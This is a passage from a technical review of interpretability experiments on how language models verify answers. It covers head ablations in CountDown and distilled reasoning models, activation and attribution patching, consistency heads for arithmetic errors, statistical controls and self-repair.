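Lee and colleagues also removed the same heads from Qwen2.5-3B, the model before reinforcement learning, using a prompt with five worked examples. Removing the 33 heads still disabled checking almost completely, if partial successes are counted. Removing the three heads had a weaker effect than in the trained model.

Lee and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning enhanced an existing mechanism and concentrated it in a few heads. They cite earlier work on how models track entities in a text, which found that fine-tuning enhanced existing mechanisms. The result for the 33 heads supports the first part of this idea, since the original model already relied on heads from this group.

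The evidence that training concentrated the check in fewer heads is weaker. Lee and colleagues chose the three heads because removing them disabled checking so effectively in the trained model, so we should expect a smaller effect in any other model. Removing three different heads might work just as well in the original model. A fair comparison would repeat the search in the original model and count how many heads must be removed to disable checking.

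The prompts also differ. The original model's prompt contains five worked examples before the puzzle, each with its own target, attempts and verdicts. The model's heads have many more numbers to attend to, and it can learn from the examples that "(this works)" follows a result equal to the target. The trained model's prompt contains only the puzzle. The examples could therefore account for part of the difference between the two models. Giving the trained model the same five examples and removing the same three heads would show how much.

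The ablations in *The Role of Attention for TinyZero Countdown* do not show what these heads were doing before training. They may have already attended to repeated numbers, and training may have changed only how later layers used their output. Or training may have changed the heads themselves. The two models have the same architecture, so researchers could copy the three heads' weights from the trained model into the original, although this would also change the keys and values used by five other heads in layer 17. If removing the three heads then had a stronger effect than it did before the copy, at least part of the change from training would be in the heads.

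### A larger reasoning model

The picture is much less tidy in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a general reasoning model with 1,920 attention heads. It also needed five worked examples. Lee and colleagues lowered the attention threshold to allow for the longer prompt, and the result depended heavily on the value they chose:

| Minimum attention to the target | Effect of removing the selected heads |
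|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% successes and 25% partial successes |
| 5% (552 heads) | mostly partial successes |
| 2.5% | many more outputs that no longer follow the format |

The researchers think the 10% threshold was too strict because it left in place many heads that put between 5% and 10% of their attention on the solution, and these could make up for the ones removed. At 2.5%, the ablation removed so many heads that the model often stopped following the format. The usable range is therefore narrow, and even at 5% the filter selects 29% of all heads.

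Ranking the 552 heads by score narrowed them to 351, or 18% of all heads in the model. Removing these 351 nearly always caused a success or partial success, and full successes were more common than when all 552 were removed. As with the probe ranking in the small model, removing more heads did less damage to checking. Lee and colleagues conclude that some of the 552 heads, or some of their interactions, do not help the model verify.

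In the partial successes, the model rejects a correct attempt and then recovers with "Wait". Lee and colleagues removed the heads only when a verdict was due, so the heads were presumably working again when the model wrote "Wait". The model could then attend to the result and the target and detect that they matched. This is a simpler explanation than the one Lee and colleagues suggest, which is that the model has a larger verification circuit.

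The small model's heads are turned back on in the same way, but it has learned to go straight from a rejection to the next attempt and seldom rechecks an earlier one. The difference between the models may therefore come partly from what they tend to write after a verdict. Keeping the heads off for the next few sentences would test this. If the larger model still recovered, other components must be able to detect the match. If it stopped recovering, the original 552 or 351 heads would matter more than the partial successes suggest, provided the longer ablation didn't also make the text incoherent.

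Checking may be far more spread out in the larger model, where disabling it took the removal of 351 heads, compared with three in the small model. But the number of heads needed depends on how they are ranked. In the small model, it varied from three to 17 with the ranking. The 351 comes from a single ranking, which relied on valid neurons found with a probe transferred from the small model, and this may have made the ranking less accurate. A better ranking could reduce the number considerably.

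The larger model is also weak evidence about reinforcement learning. It differs from the CountDown model in size, training and prompt, and any of these could explain why so many more heads were needed. Comparing saved copies of the small model from different stages of its training would be a cleaner test. If reinforcement learning concentrates an existing check in fewer heads, removing the three heads should disrupt checking more in later copies than in earlier ones on the same prompts, and a new search in each copy should find smaller sets of heads in later copies.

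## Swapping activations between runs to find heads that compare numbers

Removing a head can show that a verdict depends on it, but not whether the head detects a match or only fetches a number for later components to compare. Activation patching helps distinguish these roles. It replaces a component's activation in one run with the one from a run on another prompt. If the prompts differ in only one number, any change in the verdict must come from information that depends on that number.

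### Patching in two directions

The matched word problems that Bertolazzi and colleagues wrote suit this method, since one solution in each pair contains an error and the other doesn't. By convention, the clean prompt is the one on which the model shows the behaviour under study, and the corrupted prompt is its counterpart. Here the behaviour is detecting an error, so the clean prompt is the one that contains the error. To avoid confusion, we call that prompt faulty and its counterpart sound. Let D be the logit of "invalid" minus the logit of "valid".

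1. Run the model on the faulty prompt, store its activations and record D.
2. Run it on the sound prompt and record D.
3. Run it on the sound prompt again, but replace one head's activation with the stored one, and record D.

```
share restored = (D_patched − D_sound) / (D_faulty − D_sound)
```

Suppose D is 4 on the faulty prompt and −4 on the sound one, and the patch raises it from −4 to −1. The patch has restored 3 logits of the 8-logit difference between the two runs, or 37.5%.

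Researchers can also run the model on the faulty prompt and insert the head's activation from the sound one. If D then falls from 4 to 2, the patch has removed 25% of the difference. *How to use and interpret activation patching* calls restoring a clean activation "denoising" and inserting a corrupted one "noising". Denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether the behaviour depends on it. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, also pairs denoising with sufficiency and noising with necessity. Sufficiency has a narrow meaning here because the sound run still supplies everything the prompts share, such as the instruction to look for mistakes, and the patched head has to supply only what differs between them.

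The two directions can disagree completely. Imagine two heads, A and B, that both signal a mismatch on the faulty prompt and a match on the sound one. The verdict depends on how later layers combine the signals:

| Intervention | "Invalid" needs both signals (AND) | "Invalid" needs either signal (OR) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound prompt, restore A | valid | invalid |
| Sound prompt, restore A and B | invalid | invalid |
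| Faulty prompt, corrupt A | valid | invalid |
| Faulty prompt, corrupt A and B | valid | valid |

In the AND case, corrupting either head breaks detection, but restoring only one has no effect. In the OR case, restoring either head produces "invalid", but corrupting only one has no effect. Searching in only one direction would therefore miss both heads in one of the cases.

Error detection may well resemble the OR case. Two numbers match only if all their digits match, so a single wrong digit makes a solution invalid. If separate heads compared the first and second digits, and both digits were wrong, a search by noising would find neither head.

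Denoising can also pick out a component that only passes along the result of a comparison. Suppose a head in layer 12 compares the numbers, a head in layer 18 copies the result to the last token, and an MLP in layer 25 turns it into a verdict. The MLP's activation from the faulty run already reflects the comparison, so inserting it restores the verdict even though the MLP doesn't compare the numbers itself.

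Patching the parts of a head separately shows more detail than patching the whole head. *A Implies B* (2024) did this with logic puzzles in which a model must find the rule and facts that settle a question. In Gemma-2-9B, replacing the queries of head 11 in layer 19 with those from a prompt with a different question strongly affected the answer, so where this head attends depends on the question. For head 6 in layer 23, only the values mattered. This head attends to the same place whatever the question and copies what it finds there. For the CountDown heads, changing the target in the prompt and patching only the attention pattern would show whether the pattern carries the outcome of the comparison.

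### Estimating every patch from one gradient

Exact patching needs a separate run for each component. Bertolazzi and colleagues wanted to test the connections between components, and Qwen-2.5-1.5B has 84,715 connections at each token position. Testing them all on 5,000 prompt pairs would take about 424 million runs per position. Attribution patching covers every connection at every position with two forward passes and one backward pass per pair, or 15,000 passes in all.

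The method treats D as a function of one activation, z, and approximates that function by a straight line. For a small change in z, D changes by roughly the size of the change times the slope:

```
D(z_faulty) − D(z_sound) ≈ (z_faulty − z_sound) · g
g = gradient of D with respect to z, in the sound run
```

The two forward passes give both values of z for every component, and the backward pass gives all the gradients at once.

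For example, suppose z is a single number, 0 on the sound prompt and 1 on the faulty one, and D = −4 + 4z − z². The slope at 0 is 4, so the estimated effect is 1 × 4 = 4. Exact patching would raise D from −4 to −1, a true effect of 3. The estimate is too large because the slope falls as z increases.

Estimates on real models can be much less accurate. Bertolazzi and colleagues used edge attribution patching, a version for connections that comes from *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023). In that paper, the estimates correlated fairly weakly with the results of exact patching (R² = 0.27) and were about twice as large as the true effects.

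Researchers mainly use the scores to rank components, so overestimating every effect by the same factor would do no harm. Missing an important component is worse. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found two common ways this happens.

One is saturated attention. When a head puts nearly all its attention on one position, small changes in the match score hardly affect the weights, so the gradient is close to zero. Suppose a head divides its attention between two positions, and the difference between their scores is 6 on the sound prompt and −2 on the faulty one. The weight on the first position actually falls from 0.998 to 0.119. The slope at 6 is about 0.0025, so the estimated fall is 8 × 0.0025 = 0.02, roughly 45 times too small. The same happens with weights close to zero. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) gives a rule that a weight of 0.001 becomes large only once the score has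 changed by about log(1/0.001), or 6.9.

The estimate can also fail because of cancellation. If a head raises D by 5 directly but lowers it by 4 through later layers, its true effect is 1. An estimate that overstates the indirect part by 25% gives a total of zero. Kramár and colleagues deal with saturation by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for what comes after. To deal with cancellation, they repeat the estimate, each time blocking the gradient through a different layer.

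Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, correct the estimate by adding the next term of the Taylor series, which accounts for the curvature of D:

```
corrected estimate = (change in z) · g + ½ × (curvature along the change)
```

In the example, the second derivative of D is −2 and z changes by 1, so the correction is −1 and the result is exactly 3. A correction that is large relative to the original estimate is also a warning sign. The ratio here is 1/4, and Zhang and Wang recommend rechecking components with a ratio above 0.3. In Pythia-410M, this rule caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the components it flagged had errors that large.

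In their tests on Qwen2.5-1.5B, attribution patching's average error for the five attention heads or MLPs with the largest true effects was 14.8% of the full range of effects on the indirect-object task and 41.6% on factual recall. In GPT-2, head 11 in layer 4 had the seventh-largest true effect of any head on the indirect-object task, but attribution patching ranked it 27th and underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4.

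### Circuits for detecting an error

For each of their eight templates, Bertolazzi and colleagues used 5,000 prompt pairs to estimate the effect of every connection. They then kept the 100 connections with the largest estimates, measured faithfulness on another 1,000 pairs, and added about 20 connections at a time until faithfulness was between 99% and 101%.

| Model | Connections, error in the equation | Connections, error in the conclusion | Shared by both final circuits |
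|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 142–721 | 101–208 | 49 |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 102–340 | 100–323 | 20 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 180–443 | 200–561 | 83 |
| Phi-3-Mini-3.8B | 285–886 | 422–683 | 235 |

The ranges cover the eight templates. These circuits are tiny even for small models, but the percentages understate their size because the same connection counts separately at each token position.

The faithfulness scores come from the same 1,000 pairs that determined when to stop, so the procedure itself ensured a score near 100%. The circuit sizes are also approximate. The search began at 100 connections, and several circuits have that many or barely more, so fewer might have been enough. A poor ranking also makes a circuit too large, because unimportant connections enter before important ones. If the estimate badly understates a connection's importance, the search may stop before reaching it,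 and Bertolazzi and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits may be incomplete.

To find a mechanism that doesn't depend on the wording, they kept only connections that appeared in most or all of the templates. For errors in the conclusion, 53 connections appeared in all eight of Qwen-2.5-1.5B's circuits, and these alone reproduced nearly all of the model's preference between "valid" and "invalid". For errors in the equation, the best compromise was the 245 connections that appeared in at least five circuits.

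In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the final circuits for the two kinds of error overlap heavily. Of the 53 connections in the circuit for errors in the conclusion, 49 also belong to the circuit for errors in the equation, and these 49 reproduce about 80% of the logit difference for either kind of error. The overlap makes sense if the model compares two written numbers, since a comparison gives the same outcome whichever number is wrong. In Qwen-2.5-Math, however, the 20 shared connections reproduce only 47% of the logit difference, so much of its circuit differs between the two kinds of error.

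The location of the circuits also suggests that the model compares the equation with the final answer. Most of the important connections are at the final answer, even when the error is in the equation. A transformer reads from left to right, so a head can't make this comparison until the model has reached the final answer, whereas the model could check the addition as soon as it had read "5 + 8 = 16".

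### Heads that attend to matching digits

Bertolazzi and colleagues then looked at the attention patterns of the heads in these circuits. They averaged the pattern of head 2 in layer 12 of Qwen-2.5-1.5B over 5,000 prompts of each type, and found that its attention from the answer back to the equation depended on whether the digits matched. Qwen models split numbers into single digits, so the comparison has two parts:

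| Solution | Equation | Conclusion | Attention between first digits | Attention between second digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 5 + 8 = 13 | 13 apples | high | high |
| Error in the equation | 5 + 8 = 16 | 13 apples | high | low |
| Error in the conclusion | 5 + 8 = 13 | 16 apples | high | low |
| Same error in both | 5 + 8 = 16 | 16 apples | high | high |

They call heads with this pattern "consistency heads" and found some in all four models. They also found heads with the reverse pattern, which attend strongly to numbers that differ.

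This evidence goes further than the attention patterns Lee and colleagues used to select heads in CountDown, because it includes cases where the numbers don't match. A head that always fetched the earlier number would have shown high attention in every row.

The pattern doesn't prove that the head is specialised for checking. Every result and answer lies between 10 and 19, so the first digit is always 1 and only the second digit can reveal an error. A head that attends to any earlier copy of the current digit would produce the same table. One way to test this is to use wrong answers that repeat a digit from the problem. If the solution reads "5 + 8 = 13, so Jane has 18 apples", a head that attends to any earlier copy should attend to the 8 in the sum, whereas a head that compares the answer with the result should not.

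The models often missed an error that appeared in both places, as expected if they rely on matching numbers. When the solution stated that 5 + 8 = 16 and that Jane had 16 apples, Qwen-2.5-1.5B judged only 12.4% of pairs correctly, mostly because it labeled the faulty solution valid. Llama-3.2 scored 12.3%, and Phi-3-Mini did best with 41.0%. Qwen-2.5-Math, which had been almost perfect on single errors, scored 3.4%.

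The scores on single errors also support this. When only the equation is wrong, the model has two clues, a false sum and a mismatch, but when only the conclusion is wrong, it has just the mismatch. Yet accuracy on the two kinds of error differed by at most 1.5 percentage points in every model, so the false sum seems to have helped very little.

This is good evidence that the models mainly compare written numbers. It is weaker evidence that particular heads are responsible, since any mechanism that compared the numbers would make the same mistakes. To test whether the consistency heads produce this behaviour, researchers need to intervene on them.

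### The six-head patch

Bertolazzi and colleagues ran Qwen-2.5-1.5B on solutions with the same error in both places, which the model usually accepts. They replaced the attention patterns of six consistency heads, all in layers 12 and 13, with those from a prompt in which only the equation was wrong. The model then detected far more of the repeated errors. Similar patches to two heads in Qwen-2.5-Math, six in Llama-3.2 and five in Phi-3-Mini also improved those models' accuracy.

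However, the patch did more than swap the patterns. It also multiplied them by a scaling factor of 3.1 to 3.4, depending on the model. For Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the head's output at position i changed as follows:

```
before: sum over j of A_ij W_O W_V x_j            (weights sum to 1)
after:  3.1 × sum over j of A'_ij W_O W_V x_j     (weights sum to 3.1)
```

Here A is the head's own attention pattern and A' is the pattern from the other prompt. Softmax weights always add up to 1, so the model could not produce the patched pattern on any input.

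Suppose a head normally puts 0.6 of its attention on the matching digit and 0.4 elsewhere, while the pattern from the other prompt has 0.1 and 0.9. An ordinary swap would change the weights to 0.1 and 0.9, but with the scaling they become 0.31 and 2.79. The weight on the matching digit falls by about half, while the weight elsewhere becomes about seven times as large. The verdict might change because the head no longer signals a match, or because its output is about three times its usual size.

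Researchers could separate these explanations with two more tests, one that swaps the patterns without scaling them and one that multiplies a head's own pattern by 3.1 without swapping it. If only the combination worked, the heads would still influence the verdict, but their normal activity might be too weak to determine it.

The control is also limited. Bertolazzi and colleagues compared the six heads with only one set of six random heads, none in layer 12 or 13. The random heads may have had less effect because of where they are in the model, or because their patterns hardly differ between the two prompts. Several random sets from layers 12 and 13 would be a better comparison.

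By their description, they patched only solutions that contained an error. Any intervention that pushed the model towards "invalid" would therefore improve its score, even if it had nothing to do with matching numbers. Applying a comparable push to solutions without errors would show how much of the gain comes from a general shift towards "invalid".

Even with better controls, the experiment would show only that these heads can influence the verdict, because it inserts a mismatch signal into a run that lacks one (the denoising direction). To test whether error detection depends on these heads, researchers would take a solution with a visible mismatch and give the same heads the unscaled patterns from a sound solution. If the model still rejected the flawed solution, other components must be able to detect the mismatch.

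### A check that comes before the sum

The failure on repeated errors is puzzling because all four models could complete the sums correctly every time. A model that can work out 5 + 8 should be able to reject 16 as the answer. Bertolazzi and colleagues propose that the models fail because they compare the numbers in the middle layers, before the correct sum becomes available in higher ones.

A head in layer 12 reads the residual stream as it enters layer 12, at the current position and all earlier ones. If the sum appears only in layer 20 at the equals sign, no head in layer 12 can read it, even from a much later token. Information from a higher layer can reach lower layers only if the model outputs it as a token, which then enters at the first layer. These prompts already contain the equation, so the number that enters at the first layer is 16.

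Two kinds of evidence support the account. Bertolazzi and colleagues looked for where the models calculate by cutting the prompts off at the equals sign and patching activations between problems with different sums, such as 5 + 8 and 3 + 9. The resulting circuits had 100 to 300 connections, mostly in the higher layers. They also trained linear probes to predict the correct sum from the residual stream, using solutions with the wrong number in both places so that the correct sum didn't appear in the text. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the probes succeeded only in the higher layers.

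*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025) found a similar delay when Gemma 2 2B added three-digit numbers. Probes at layer 5 could already recover the digits of both inputs with 88% to 100% accuracy, but probes could recover the first digit of the correct sum with over 90% accuracy only in much later layers. This is evidence against the probes doing the addition themselves, since they would then have recovered the sum as soon as the inputs were available.

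The other models fit the timing account less well. Probes had moderate success in the middle layers of both Phi-3-Mini and Qwen-2.5-Math. That might explain why Phi-3-Mini was the best at detecting repeated errors. But Qwen-2.5-Math was the worst, so having the sum available early evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will use it.

To test the account, Bertolazzi and colleagues took the residual stream in layer 22 of Qwen-2.5-1.5B at the first digit of the result and added it to the stream in layer 1 at the second digit. At the first digit, the model has processed "5 + 8 = 1" and is about to predict the next digit, so its state in layer 22 should contain the correct digit, 3. Adding that state in layer 1 puts the 3 alongside the written 6 before the middle layers compare the numbers.

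Accuracy on repeated errors rose by around 81%, presumably meaning percentage points, which would take it from 12.4% to about 93%. Accuracy when only the equation was wrong didn't fall much, so the model seems to have kept the written digit and gained the correct one. If the added state had replaced the written 6 with a 3, "5 + 8 = 16" followed by 13 apples would have looked like a match, and the model should have started to accept it.

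Similar additions produced large gains in Qwen-2.5-Math and Phi-3-Mini but only a modest one in Llama-3.2. Bertolazzi and colleagues attribute the difference to the simplicity of their method. Llama-3.2 also doesn't split numbers into single digits, so it doesn't predict the second digit at a separate position, which may make the transfer less effective.

The result is strong evidence that these models could detect repeated errors if the right information reached the lower layers. It is less clear that the correct sum made the difference, because a state from layer 22 contains much other information and may be unlike anything that normally appears in layer 1. A useful control would add the state from a problem whose sum equals the wrong number. For "5 + 8 = 16" and 16 apples, researchers could add the state from 7 + 9. If the model is using the sum, it should still accept the solution. If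 it rejects the solution, the added state is probably disrupting the comparison in some other way.

All of these experiments use sums of two single-digit numbers and models with at most 3.8 billion parameters. Bertolazzi and colleagues offered the separation as an explanation of why "current LLMs" miss simple errors in their preprint, but limited the claim to smaller models in the published version. A larger model might complete simple sums in earlier layers, in time for the comparison, or it might also check for errors in later layers.

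The models also judged solutions written by someone else. A model checking its own work has normally written down its sum, so a correct result gets back to the lower layers through the text. But if it writes 16 by mistake and then uses that number in its conclusion, it creates the kind of repeated error that these models miss.

Sun and colleagues' results suggest that a model may still contain the information needed to catch such a mistake. In their three-digit problems, probes could recover the first digit of the correct sum even when Gemma 2 2B was about to write the wrong one. Other probes predicted with over 90% accuracy, on a balanced set of problems, whether the model's first digit would be right. These probes performed near chance in the early layers and well only in the later ones, so a check in the middle layers might come too early to use this information. Researchers would have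 to repeat the patching experiments on mistakes the model makes in its own solutions to find out.

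## Testing whether a component is necessary

Lee and colleagues describe the three heads they found in layer 17 as a necessary component of their model's check. But removing all three shows only that the model needs at least one of them. Even this weaker claim could be wrong, because other heads in the same layer might matter just as much, or the ablation might damage something besides checking. These two possibilities need separate tests.

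### Random heads and matched heads

The usual control is to remove the same number of heads at random, in case the model is simply fragile.

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, show how such a control can change how a result is interpreted. They looked for the heads that make a model's answers to everyday questions resemble people's. One question is whether soup on a table gets warmer or colder after someone turns on the stove. Using activation patching, they separated heads that respond to the relation in a problem, such as "north of", from heads that respond to irrelevant content, such as whether the object is a painting or a mountain. They then zeroed the top k heads of each kind in gemma-4-12b. For each k, they also zeroed k heads drawn at random from the other heads, repeating the draw five times.

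Removing the content-sensitive heads reduced the match with human answers much more than removing random heads did. Removing the relation-sensitive heads reduced it less than removing random heads did. Without the comparison to random heads, any drop after removing the relation-sensitive heads could have been mistaken for evidence that human-like answers depend on them.

The random heads could come from any layer, though. Content-sensitive heads tend to be in earlier layers than relation-sensitive ones, and damage to an early layer affects more of the network. Depth might therefore explain part of the difference.

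Yang and colleagues controlled for depth in their study of abstract patterns. For each high-scoring head they removed, the control removed the lowest-scoring head in the same layer. This shows that depth alone doesn't explain the damage. But the lowest-scoring head in a layer may do very little on any task, so a random head from that layer would better represent an ordinary one.

Lee and colleagues drew their control heads at random without matching them for layer. Of the 31.7 million possible triples of heads in their model, about 1 in 1,600 has all three heads in one layer, and about 1 in 5,800 has three heads that all pass the filter for attention to the target. Unlike the chosen triple, their five random triples therefore almost certainly each spanned more than one layer and included at least one head that fails the filter.

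Heads 1, 3 and 13 would be a closer match because they are also in layer 17 and pass the filter. If removing them left checking intact, neither the layer nor the attention threshold could explain the original result. There is a hint of this in the alternative ranking with N = 100, which begins with heads 3 and 1 in layer 17 and a head in layer 12. If the rankings list heads in the order they were removed, the model could still validate at least one solution without these three.

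Researchers could even test every alternative triple in layer 17, since the layer's 13 other heads form 286 of them. In ten of these triples, all three heads share keys and values with the chosen heads.

Control heads should also have outputs similar in size to those of the heads being tested. The score that Lee and colleagues used tends to be higher for heads with large weights, and zeroing a large output may disturb later layers regardless of the information it carries. Researchers can measure the average length of each head's output just before the verdict and choose controls of similar length. If no other head has outputs that large, they can subtract a random vector of the same length from the residual stream.

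### How much five random triples can show

Lee and colleagues report the average over their five random triples. An average success rate of 20% could mean that one triple disabled checking completely and the other four had no effect. Suppose, in the best case, that none of the five disabled checking. If a share p of all triples would disable it, five random draws would miss them all with probability (1 − p)^5. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 0.05:

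```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
p         = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)
```

| Random triples tested, none of which disables checking | Upper bound on the share that would |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The baseline of five harmless triples can't rule out that almost half of all triples are as damaging as the chosen one, though that seems unlikely.

The evidence that turning off the chosen triple disables checking is much stronger. If it did so in all 300 puzzles, the lower bound on the rate at which it disables checking would be 0.05^(1/300), or 99.0%. Lee and colleagues call the result "near perfect" in one place, so the true count may be slightly lower. If it were 297, the bound would still be about 97.4%.

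Testing this triple on more puzzles would give a more precise failure rate, but it wouldn't show how unusual the triple is. That requires testing more triples, each on only a few puzzles. Twenty puzzles per triple would be enough, because disabling a triple as damaging as the chosen one would make the model fail nearly all of them. Testing 299 random triples this way would take 5,980 runs, compared with 1,500 for testing five triples on 300 puzzles each.

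Researchers can also rank the chosen triple among the random ones by effect size. With five random triples as controls, an ordinary triple would have the largest effect of the six with probability 1/6, so the p-value can't fall below 1/6, or about 0.17. It takes 19 controls to reach 0.05 and 99 to reach 0.01.

These p-values assume that the researchers chose the three heads before seeing their effect. But Lee and colleagues removed ranked heads until validation failed, so a fairer baseline would repeat the search with the 33 heads in random order. If validation fails exactly when all three heads are gone, a random order would need 25.5 removals on average and would need only three with probability 1/5,456. Three removals is far fewer than expected by chance, even allowing for the several rankings they tried.

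A random order would include all three heads in its first 17 removals 12.5% of the time, so the weaker rankings, which needed 17 removals, may be little better than chance. This comparison is rough because two of the rankings disabled checking without removing all three heads.

### Other abilities, problems and formats

A head that detects a repeated number may detect other repetitions too. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small does the indirect-object task. If a sentence introduces Mary and John and then John gives something away, the model should continue with "Mary". They found two heads that attend from the second "John" back to the first. The same heads attended to earlier copies of a token in sequences of random tokens, so their role isn't limited to names.

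If the CountDown heads work in this way, removing them could disrupt any task that depends on noticing a repetition. They might still be necessary for checking, but their activity would not be specific to verdicts. Researchers could test this by removing the heads while the model completes sentences about Mary and John, copies a list or does plain arithmetic. Lee and colleagues switched the heads off only at verdicts, so their results don't show what the heads do elsewhere.

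Testing on new puzzles shows whether the heads matter beyond the puzzles used to find them. Testing on new formats is also important because the trained model always writes "(this works)" or "(not 28)". The heads might be necessary for that wording but not for recognising a solution when the model is prompted to use different wording.

A proposed mechanism should also predict how the intact model behaves on unusual inputs. Wang and colleagues concluded that GPT-2 small finds the right name partly by excluding the one that appears twice. To test this, they added a sentence that repeats the right name too, such as a remark that Mary had a good day. The model then ranked the wrong name above the right one in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated the wrong name instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the increase.

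For CountDown, researchers could write the target in the prompt as "twenty-eight". A head that attends to an earlier copy of the same digits would then have no copy to attend to, so the model should struggle to accept 28 on its first attempt. Once the model has rejected an attempt by writing "(not 28)", the digits are in the context and checking should improve. The unfamiliar prompt might also make the model struggle, so a control prompt could spell out one of the other numbers instead.

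### A second kind of ablation

Researchers could also repeat the test with a milder intervention than mean ablation. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how language models recover from corrupted inputs, makes a head attend equally to every position up to the current one.

If a head's attention were spread evenly over a context of 200 tokens, a head that normally puts 40% of its attention on the target would put only 0.5% there. Its output would still depend on the input, because it would pass on an average of what it reads. If this change disabled checking, the heads would matter because of where they attend. If checking survived this change but failed under mean ablation, the heads would apparently need to supply only an average of the whole context.

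The procedure also changes heads in only one layer at a time, either a random set of four or six of the layer's eight heads, or all eight. Doing the same in layer 17 of the CountDown model would show how many of that layer's 16 heads can lose their attention patterns before checking fails.

### When later components take over

Even a well-controlled ablation can miss a component that the model uses, because later components sometimes make up for the loss within the same forward pass. This is called self-repair. Wang and colleagues found it in GPT-2 small, where three heads near the end of the model copy the right name to the output. Removing all three reduced the logit difference by only 5%, although the researchers had expected the model to fail without them.

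They then repeated their search on the damaged model and selected the eight heads that now supported the right name most directly. In the intact model, four of these backup heads had already worked much like the removed ones, while the others had attended to both names equally or mainly to the wrong one.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so rewards spare capacity. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a model with seven billion parameters that had never had dropout. They removed whole attention layers, one at a time, on 1,209 factual prompts, and measured the logit of the model's top answer. Their analysis separates two effects:

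```
direct effect = change in the logit if later components stay as they were
total effect  = change in the logit if later components respond
compensation  = total effect − direct effect
```

Suppose a layer adds 3 to the logit, so removing it has a direct effect of −3. If a later attention layer then adds 1.4 more than before and a late MLP layer subtracts 0.7 less, the total effect is −3 + 1.4 + 0.7 = −0.9. The later layers have restored 2.1 of the 3 logits, or 70%. McGrath and colleagues report about the same share for the middle layers of their model.

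Both kinds of response occurred in their experiments. Another attention layer often gave the answer more support, and late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, lowered it less. When they removed layers around the 23rd of 32, nearly all the compensation came from the MLPs.

MLP neurons can partly compensate for a removed head without a backup, an effect that *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) calls anti-erasure. If a head writes x and later neurons respond by writing −0.7x, the net contribution is 0.3x. Removing the head also removes the response, so the output loses only 0.3x. The paper also attributes some self-repair to the final normalisation. If removing a head shortens the residual stream vector from 10 to 9, rescaling it to a standard length makes everything that remains 11% larger than it was with the head in place.

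A backup head can completely hide another head's role. Suppose head A adds 6 to the logit difference D when the written result matches the target. Head B, in a later layer, adds 6 when there is a match that A has not signalled. Neither head adds anything for a wrong attempt, and the rest of the model always contributes −3.

| Condition | Output of A on a match | Output of B on a match | D, correct attempt | D, wrong attempt |
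|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 6 | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| A removed | 0 | 6 | 3 | −3 |
| B removed | 6 | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| Both removed | 0 | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| A removed, B held at its original output | 0 | 0 | −3 | −3 |

Removing either head alone has no effect, even on the logit difference. Removing both makes correct and wrong attempts indistinguishable. The last row gives A's direct effect, −6, measured by removing A while preventing B from compensating. This test identifies A but not B, because B contributes nothing in the intact model. To find B, researchers have to remove A and then search again, as Wang and colleagues did.

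By the usual definition, component A isn't necessary, because the model checks just as well without it. Yet the intact model relies on A for every correct attempt. McGrath and colleagues therefore caution against concluding that a component is unimportant because ablating it has little effect. The ablation shows whether the model can do without the component, but the intact model may still use it.

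Self-repair does not undermine the main CountDown result, since it would have made the ablation less effective. But a head that Lee and colleagues left out might contribute to every verdict and still appear unimportant because others compensate. Layer 17 is near the middle of a 36-layer model, and McGrath and colleagues found compensation to be strongest in the middle of the model they studied.

The 14-billion-parameter model's recovery with "Wait" differs from self-repair because it comes several tokens after the wrong verdict, whereas self-repair happens before the model writes the next token.

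### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Because of the backup heads, Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging a circuit. F(S) is the average logit difference when the components in S work normally and average activations replace the rest. M is the full model, C is the circuit, and K is a set of components to remove from both.

```
faithfulness: F(C) is close to F(M)
completeness: F(C without K) is close to F(M without K), for every K within C
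minimality:   for every v in C there is some K within C, not containing v,
              such that removing v from (C without K) changes F a lot
```

In the two-head example, a circuit that leaves out B is perfectly faithful on correct attempts, because D is 3 with or without B, but it fails the completeness test. Removing A from the circuit changes D to −3, while removing A from the full model leaves D at 3 because B takes over.

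Adding B makes the circuit complete. Removing only A from the new circuit changes nothing, but removing B first and then A lowers D by 6, which shows that A belongs in the circuit. The minimality test therefore allows researchers to remove other components first.

Wang and colleagues describe a circuit of 26 attention heads. Its average logit difference came within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, for a faithfulness of 87%. A smaller circuit without the backup heads was more faithful, coming within 0.1, but removing random sets or whole classes of heads showed that it was much less complete.

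The larger circuit passed those completeness tests, but its 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test. Wang and colleagues also searched step by step for sets of heads on which the circuit and the model disagreed. On the worst set they found, the two differed by 3.09, or 87% of the full model's logit difference. The circuit therefore leaves out something important that the random tests did not detect. Each of its components passed the minimality test, although some changed the logit difference by only about 1%.

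A faithfulness score can also hide errors because it is an average. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4 on each of two prompt pairs, and the circuit has 2 on one and 6 on the other. The ratios are 50% and 150%, so average faithfulness is 100% although the circuit matches the model on neither pair. Pairs on which the full model's logit difference is close to zero can distort the average further. If the model's difference is 0.5 and the circuit's is 1.5, the ratio is 300%.

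The spread over individual pairs would show how closely Bertolazzi and colleagues' circuits reproduce the model and how much the circuits' errors cancel out. A test of necessity would instead remove the circuit and leave the rest of the model in place. If the model could still detect errors, the circuit would be sufficient but not necessary.

### Putting activity back and leaving heads out

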